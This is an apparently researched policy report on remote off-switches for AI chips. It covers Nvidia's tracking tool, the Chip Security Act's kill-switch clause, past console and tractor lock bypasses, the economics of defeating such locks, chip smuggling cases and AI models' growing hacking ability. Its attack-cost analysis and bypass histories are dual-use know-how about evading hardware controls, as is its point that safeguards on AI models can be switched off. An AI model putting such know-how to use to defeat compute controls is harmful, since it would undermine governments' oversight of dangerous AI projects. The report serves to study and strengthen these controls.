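This standard suits a treaty whose members let inspectors in. It is much less useful against smugglers, because inspectors can't examine chips they can't find. It also leaves an altered chip running, so if the switch is meant to stop a dangerous project within days, discovering the tampering at the next inspection may be too late.

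### What chips on sale today can do

The H100 has many of the components that an off-switch would need. Nvidia fuses secret keys into each chip at the factory, and the chip checks its firmware for a valid signature and can produce signed reports about its own state. Companies use these features to protect their data on rented computers, but none of them makes the chip stop when a licence expires.

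Nvidia has gone further with tracking. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that can verify the location and identity of its chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre processors. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It also announced a compliance chief who will report to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither source describes a way to shut chips down.

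A tracking tool can still support weaker enforcement. If a customer's chips stop showing up in the tool, Nvidia can investigate and refuse to sell that customer more chips, but the missing ones will keep working.

### The Chip Security Act and its clause on kill switches

The US Congress is considering a similar approach in the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require ways of checking whether exported advanced AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Exporters might use regular inspections, signed statements from a trusted company, or signals that show roughly where a chip is.

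In the signal method, a trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Researchers whom Ansari cites estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

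The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* would have required the department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include slowing or disabling them. The department would then have had to require any methods it judged appropriate in exported chips. Two months later, the revised U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) removed such methods from the study. It added that nothing in the act directs the department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places.

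The clause remained in the June 2026 version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It says only that the act does not order the department to require kill switches. It does not stop a manufacturer from installing one voluntarily, and a separate clause preserves the department's other powers over exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, overstates the clause in *The Chip Security Act*, which says that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

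The June version also says that the act does not mandate location checks that require physical changes to chips and does not apply to chips in the United States. Petrie's security blocks would therefore go well beyond what the act orders. However, the department would have to keep studying ways to prevent tampering and estimate the cost of defeating them "at-scale".

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In July, Senate negotiators planned to add it to the annual defence bill along with two other measures on chip exports, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). China objected, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

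On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Scott was the last legislator whose approval the plan needed. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the defence bill but had not released the final text. Congress had not yet passed the bill, so the act was not law and its wording could still change.

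### The industry's objections

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed even the tracking requirements, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him something different in private. He recalls their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster wants the act to pass and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia's decision in November to require Fleet Intelligence supports his account. Nvidia evidently thinks tracking works well enough to impose on its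 own customers, though cooperative customers are easier to track than smugglers.

A security objection applies more directly to off-switches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that criminals or foreign governments could use the mechanism themselves. American and allied hospitals, armed forces and power systems run the same models of chip, so an attacker who could trigger the switch might shut down those systems as well as a smuggler's data centre. Any flaw that let attackers in could remain in older chips for years after manufacturers had fixed it in new ones.

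The centre was criticising the original bill, and it exaggerates when it says that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing kill switches. The bill would have required the switches only if the department studied them and judged them appropriate. The centre's historical example is more persuasive. In 1993 the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but gave the government a way to listen in. The government repeatedly said the chip was secure. A year later, a researcher at AT&T found a major design flaw in the government's access feature. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

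To shut down chips that use a dead-man switch, an attacker would have to stop licences from reaching them, because there is no "off" command to send. Petrie would make each licence last for days, to give operators time to restore a broken connection or bring in licences by satellite or courier. Permanently losing the signing keys would be much worse, because every chip that depended on them would stop for good. He recommends keeping backups of the keys in several places.

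Foreign customers may worry more about the government that holds the keys than about hackers. If Washington alone issued licences, it could shut down data centres in any country that used American chips. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling and expects many states to find it unacceptable. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers.

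Petrie and others suggest sharing the power among several governments. If five governments each held a key and any three could approve a licence, no single government could shut down the chips, and a thief would need three keys to issue false licences. But three governments could stop every chip by withdrawing together. Requiring all five to approve would make theft harder, but would let any one of them shut down everyone's chips. Ansari found no proposal that describes such an arrangement in detail.

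## How long an AI chip off-switch might hold against its operator

The table has eight rows for five cases because two of the cases cover several consoles. Times are counted from the day each product went on sale.

| Lock | What failed first | Time to first bypass | Time to usable bypass | Known spread | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's mining limiter (2021) | Nvidia released a signed driver without the limit | Under 3 weeks | Under 3 weeks; for the revised version, 3 months in part and 11 in full | Unknown | About $6 a day per RTX 3080 in September 2021, $2 in May 2022 |
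| PlayStation (1994) | Every disc in a region carried the same code | About a year or less from the Western launch | The same | Unknown | Copied and imported games |
| Xbox (2001) | A secret key crossed the circuit board unencrypted | 6½ months | No firm date; a method without a modchip after 20 months | Unknown | Copied games, a cheap Linux computer |
| Xbox 360 (2005) | A disc drive accepted altered firmware | About a year or less | 15 months or less, for copied games | Unknown; press estimates of up to a million banned consoles | Copied games |
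| PlayStation 3 (2006) | A USB device took over the operating system | 3 years 9 months | The same | Unknown | Copied games, Linux |
| Xbox One (2013) | Two timed disturbances defeated the permanent boot program | 12 years 4 months | None yet | No product on sale | Copied games, prestige |
| John Deere tractors | Altered copies of the dealers' repair program spread | No single launch date | In use by 2017 | Unknown | Days saved at harvest, lower repair bills |
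| Diesel emissions controls | Engine computers accepted replacement software | No single launch date | About 3 years or less for many models | 9% to 15% of newer heavy pickups | Fuel, power, fewer repairs |

In seven of the eight rows, the first successful attackers imitated a code, read a key from a circuit board, or ran software that the device accepted. Only the first successful attack on the Xbox One required disturbing the inside of a chip, and that console's lock lasted by far the longest.

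These cases are too few to average, and they make locks look stronger or weaker than they are, depending on what is missing. This report includes them because people broke the locks. If manufacturers sold fifty kinds of locked device, and owners defeated ten of the locks within four years but never defeated the other forty, someone who studied only the ten would conclude that no lock lasts more than four years. Some real locks have held, such as those on the later Xbox One models, which still have no public bypass, and a lock that nobody attacks leaves no record. Secret bypasses, on the other hand, make locks look stronger than they are, and an AI company or an intelligence agency would have far more reason than a hobbyist to keep a bypass secret.

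### When a bypass pays

The record is more useful for showing what an attacker weighs up than for predicting a date. A bypass pays when

*N* × *V* > *R* + *N* × *c*

where *N* is the number of chips, *V* is the value regained from each one, *R* is the one-time cost of research, and *c* is the cost of unlocking each chip once the research is done.

Rental prices give a rough value for *V*. In mid-October 2026 companies were paying $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, while the typical advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If electricity, cooling, staff and idle time take 74 cents of the $2.74, $2 an hour remains. One chip then earns $17,520 a year, and 10,000 chips earn about $175 million.

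Petrie's main adversary has about $1 billion to spend. If an operator with 10,000 chips spent all of that on research and could then unlock each chip at no cost, it would need nearly six years to recover the money, by which time the chips would be old. An operator with 100,000 chips would recover it in about seven months.

The cost of unlocking each chip changes this result most for large operators. If every chip needed $20,000 of laboratory work, the smaller fleet would take 6.8 years to break even instead of 5.7. The larger one would take more than twenty months instead of seven, because its owner would have to spend another $2 billion. At $100,000 a chip, no operator could break even in less than 5.7 years, however many chips it had. Making every chip expensive to unlock may therefore deter a giant company even if the cost of research doesn't.

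The $1 billion is Petrie's assumed budget, and nobody knows what a bypass would cost. Andrew Huang read the first Xbox's key using main parts that cost about $83. If defeating an AI chip's off-switch took $10 million of research and almost nothing per chip, an operator with 10,000 chips would recover the money in three weeks.

Newer chips also earn more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the implied rent of Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. At that rate, 10,000 of them would bring in $834 million a year before running costs and repay the $1 billion in about fourteen months.

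Bypassing the off-switch gains an operator the full rental value of its chips only if it has no legal way to run them. An operator that could get a licence by following the rules would gain much less, perhaps only the money it saved by not complying. An operator running chips illegally might also have to charge less, because reputable customers would stay away. But if a shutdown stopped most of the world's AI chips, those still running could become extremely valuable. A government that believed its survival depended on an AI project might not care whether the bypass ever paid for itself.

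Nvidia's mining limiter had to hold only until Ethereum mining ended, but demand for AI chips has no such end date. Nvidia launched the H100 in 2022, yet SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting one on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

### Would thousands of copies have saved these locks?

The locks on the PlayStation, the RTX 3060 and the tractor in the table would still have been defeated if each product had contained 10,000 copies of its check, as Petrie proposes for AI chips. A modchip would have satisfied every copy in a PlayStation, because they would all have checked for the same region code. Nvidia's signed driver would have passed every copy in an RTX 3060. The dealers' program would have worked on the tractor no matter who ran it.

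Petrie proposes thousands of checks, and even one extra would have made the Xbox One much harder to break. Markus Gaasedelen's attack on the console needs two disturbances and succeeds in roughly one attempt in 10,000. If the attacker also had to get past a second, independent check with the same odds in the same attempt, the chance would fall to one in 100 million. At one attempt a second, the average wait would rise from nearly three hours to more than three years.

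He would strengthen them further by having the blocks check at different, random times, so that one disturbance could not affect all the checks at once. Detectors could cancel a block's allowance if they detected an attack. Editing the circuits directly would also be difficult, because the most common editing tools are too coarse for the tiny features of an advanced chip.

Redundancy therefore protects well against the kind of attack that came first in one row of the table, but poorly against the failures in the other seven. Petrie's blocks may not fail in the same way, because a security block only has to check a licence and count, whereas a games console has to read discs, run thousands of programs and accept updates for years. Designers have fewer chances to make a mistake in a simple circuit. But even a very short program can contain several mistakes, as the first Xbox's 512-byte program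 did.

Ansari doubts that the blocks could stay as small as Petrie suggests. Smartcard designers have learned that a secure circuit also needs protection against attackers who study its power use or try to induce faults, which takes up space. An H100 seems to have room for this, since 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5% of its transistors even if each grew to five times its planned size. The larger difficulty is that a more complicated block would take more work to design and check.

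To guard against shared mistakes, Petrie proposes putting several different designs in the same chip. Suppose there are three, each controlling operations that the chip needs, and each has a 20% chance of containing a logical flaw that an attacker can find. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three designs fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If there is also a 5% chance of a mistake common to all three, such as a factory test feature that someone forgot to turn off, the total rises to about 5.8%, most of it from the common mistake. Separate teams and reviews would therefore help more than a fourth or fifth design.

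A stolen signing key is harder to deal with. Petrie would build the authority's public key permanently into the circuit so that an operator could not replace it. But the authority could not replace it either, so if the matching private key leaked, chips already sold would keep accepting forged licences. Sony had a similar problem with the PlayStation 3.

Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to sign a licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips were divided into twenty equal batches, stealing one batch's key would free 50,000 chips instead of a million. Both measures work only if the keys are kept separate, because twenty keys in one building with one set of administrators might all leak at once.

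Wrongly approved code mainly threatens Petrie's earlier firmware version. Petrie acknowledges that one flawed release with a valid signature could remain usable indefinitely on chips whose owners had not installed a later update. He also mentions that an employee of the chipmaker might deliberately create a modified version. The security blocks avoid this danger because they run no replaceable firmware, but they still accept any licence the authority signs, including one granted to an operator who lied about where the chips are. Dividing the key among five governments gives little protection if all five rely on the same false report.

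### How AI operators differ from console owners

Few organisations run 10,000 advanced AI chips, and those that do need large buildings and a lot of electricity. A government can find most of them much more easily than it could find the owners of half a million altered pickup trucks. The operators also depend on the chipmaker for software, replacement parts and the next generation of processors. An Xbox owner banned from Microsoft's network could still play alone, but an AI company that lost access to new Nvidia chips might fall behind its competitors within a year or two.

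AI chips also cost too much for most hobbyists. Thousands of people could afford to ruin a games console, and they shared what they learned openly. Attackers of an AI chip may need to buy several at tens of thousands of dollars each and work in secret, so each group might have to repeat discoveries that console hackers would have read about online.

These are good reasons to expect an AI off-switch to last longer than a similar lock on a consumer product, but they are weaker against an operator that has already decided to break with the chipmaker. A government that has seized a data centre won't be buying the next chip. It may also protect its engineers from prosecution, which console hackers had reason to fear under the US ban on circumvention tools.

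Each bypass is also more serious because there are few operators. A modchip seller had to persuade 100,000 people to unlock 100,000 consoles, whereas one AI company could unlock as many chips by itself. The share of chips unlocked could therefore jump from zero to a dangerous level without advertising or a public market.

Ansari expects the type of attack to depend on the operator. Commercial companies would mostly look for weak firmware and flaws in the way a chip checks its licence. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack some chips physically. States could reverse-engineer a chip completely, but editing thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical even for them. Ansari considers a backdoor inserted by a state during design or manufacturing a more serious threat, because every chip from that production run would contain it.

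That last possibility has no parallel in the table. Console owners had to attack a product after it left the factory. A state that secretly influenced the factory could have a bypass built into all 10,000 blocks before the chips went on sale. Petrie's proposal to take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips might catch a change made in manufacturing, if the inspectors had a trustworthy design to compare the chips with.

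### Smuggling as evidence of motive

People already take large risks to get AI chips where US law forbids their sale. In March 2026 the United States charged three men with diverting servers containing such chips to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the men directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

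Prosecutors say the group filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to convince inspectors that the real machines had never left. Security cameras allegedly recorded two men using a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto the replicas. One defendant was a co-founder and senior vice-president of the company that made the servers. The defendants are presumed innocent. The most serious charge carries up to twenty years in prison.

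A new indictment on 8 December added a defendant, Shuwei Sam Shao, and alleged that some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The department said that one of Shao's companies develops parts for missile and radar systems.

If the allegations are true, these buyers had more than enough money for attack research. Spending $100 million on a bypass would add only 4% to the price of $2.5 billion worth of servers, which the buyers might accept to get working chips.

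The case is much weaker evidence of whether they could succeed. Today's chips have no off-switch, so smuggled chips work when they arrive and nobody has had to defeat a switch. Forging paperwork and labelling replicas require different skills from finding a flaw in a circuit. An off-switch might well stop smugglers who are good only at deception, but deception could also be enough, because an authority that believed the false paperwork might keep issuing genuine licences for chips in the wrong country.

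A second case somewhat supports the view that buyers depend on the manufacturer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to send chips to China through Thailand. Nvidia told CRN, in *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, that the buyers had failed its background checks and received no processors from Nvidia. But the company has an interest in presenting its checks as effective, and the alleged smugglers in the first case obtained a great many servers through another manufacturer.

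### AI and the cost of attack research

The research cost in the break-even rule may also be falling, because AI systems have become much better at finding security flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

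AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI also tested the models on networks, not chips. A model can try thousands of ways into a network by sending messages, but it can't see inside a chip without laboratory equipment and someone to operate it.

The tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* come a little closer because they include real hardware as well as software. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category, which is probably a better guide than the easier ones to how a well-designed chip would hold up.

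Cheaper analysis would therefore reduce only part of the cost. If a $1 billion project spent $600 million analyzing the design and $400 million on laboratory work, a 90% cut in the cost of analysis would reduce the total to $460 million. The operator with 10,000 chips would then break even in about two years and seven months instead of nearly six years.

Safeguards on commercial models might not prevent this. A leading AI laboratory could use its own models with the safeguards turned off, and it might be the operator that the off-switch was meant to stop. Others could use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found in 2025 that these were six to ten months behind the best models on cybersecurity tasks, and the gap has since narrowed.

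Chip designers can use the same AI tools as attackers. MacDonald and colleagues' AI agents found dozens of previously unknown bugs in the kind of root of trust that an off-switch might depend on. But designers have to find their mistakes before manufacturing, because the circuit can't be changed afterward, and attackers can try again each time a better model appears. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity task that AI could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year, and many chips stay in use for five years.

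### Years to prepare, and days or months to react

Two periods determine whether an off-switch will work in an emergency. The preparation period starts when an operator first gets the chips, or when it gets the design, if that comes first. The shutdown period starts when the authority stops issuing licences.

While an operator prepares to defeat the off-switch, its chips have valid licences and do ordinary work, so the authority may not notice that the operator is studying a few of them in its own laboratory. Inspections are a weak defence at this stage. If the operator has altered three of its 10,000 chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have about a 9% chance of finding an altered chip, even if every alteration leaves a visible trace.

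If the operator has a bypass ready when licences stop, the off-switch holds only for as long as the bypass takes to install. Suppose each chip needs an hour of skilled work and the operator has fifty technicians working eight hours a day. They can unlock 400 chips a day, so 10,000 would take 25 days and 100,000 would take 250. A bypass that used a logical flaw or a stolen key could unlock all of them in hours.

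An operator that had not prepared would have to do the research after its chips had stopped. The console and mining cases suggest that doing it earlier can save months. The first Xbox's secret program went unbroken for six and a half months, but the Linux group broke its replacement within days of getting the revised consoles. NiceHash took more than eleven months to remove the mining limit from most of Nvidia's restricted cards, then only twelve more days to remove it from the last two models. Both groups were faster the second time because they already understood an earlier version of the lock.

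A well-built off-switch could plausibly hold for months against a commercial operator that had never planned to defeat it. Planners should assume it might not hold at all against a state that had owned the chips for several years. The estimate for commercial operators rests on only a few cases, and there is no public record of what a state can do against such a lock.

Regulators can limit the damage by changing the design with each generation of chips. Emberson and Owen, whom Petrie cites, estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months, which would multiply it 64-fold in five years. An attacker who spent those five years defeating one generation would unlock chips that provided less than 2% of the total by then. This works only if the new generation does not repeat the old one's flaws. Microsoft's revised Xbox did repeat a flaw, because it sent a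 new key across the same exposed connection.

Spurious halts could lead companies that had no intention of defying a shutdown to start developing a bypass, much as false alarms gave law-abiding truckers a reason to delete their emissions controls. If a failure of the licensing servers stopped 100,000 AI chips for one day, their operator would lose $4.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. Four such days a year would cost $96 million over five years. The company could justify spending tens of millions of dollars on a way to keep its chips running, and its engineers might sincerely regard this as reliability work. New management, or a government that took over the data centre, could later use the same method to ignore a real shutdown.

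Petrie's redundancy could make false halts more common, because every block has to work for the chip to calculate correctly. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail each year, or 1,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000. Petrie expects the methods chipmakers already use to prevent faults in other circuits to reduce this risk. A manufacturer could also replace failed chips quickly, so that customers would not have to look for their own remedy the way farmers did when they could not get a dealer's technician in time.

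Early renewal would prevent other false halts, but the longer licences it needs would make shutdown slower. If licences lasted a week and chips renewed them three days before they expired, a two-day failure of the licensing servers would not halt any chips.
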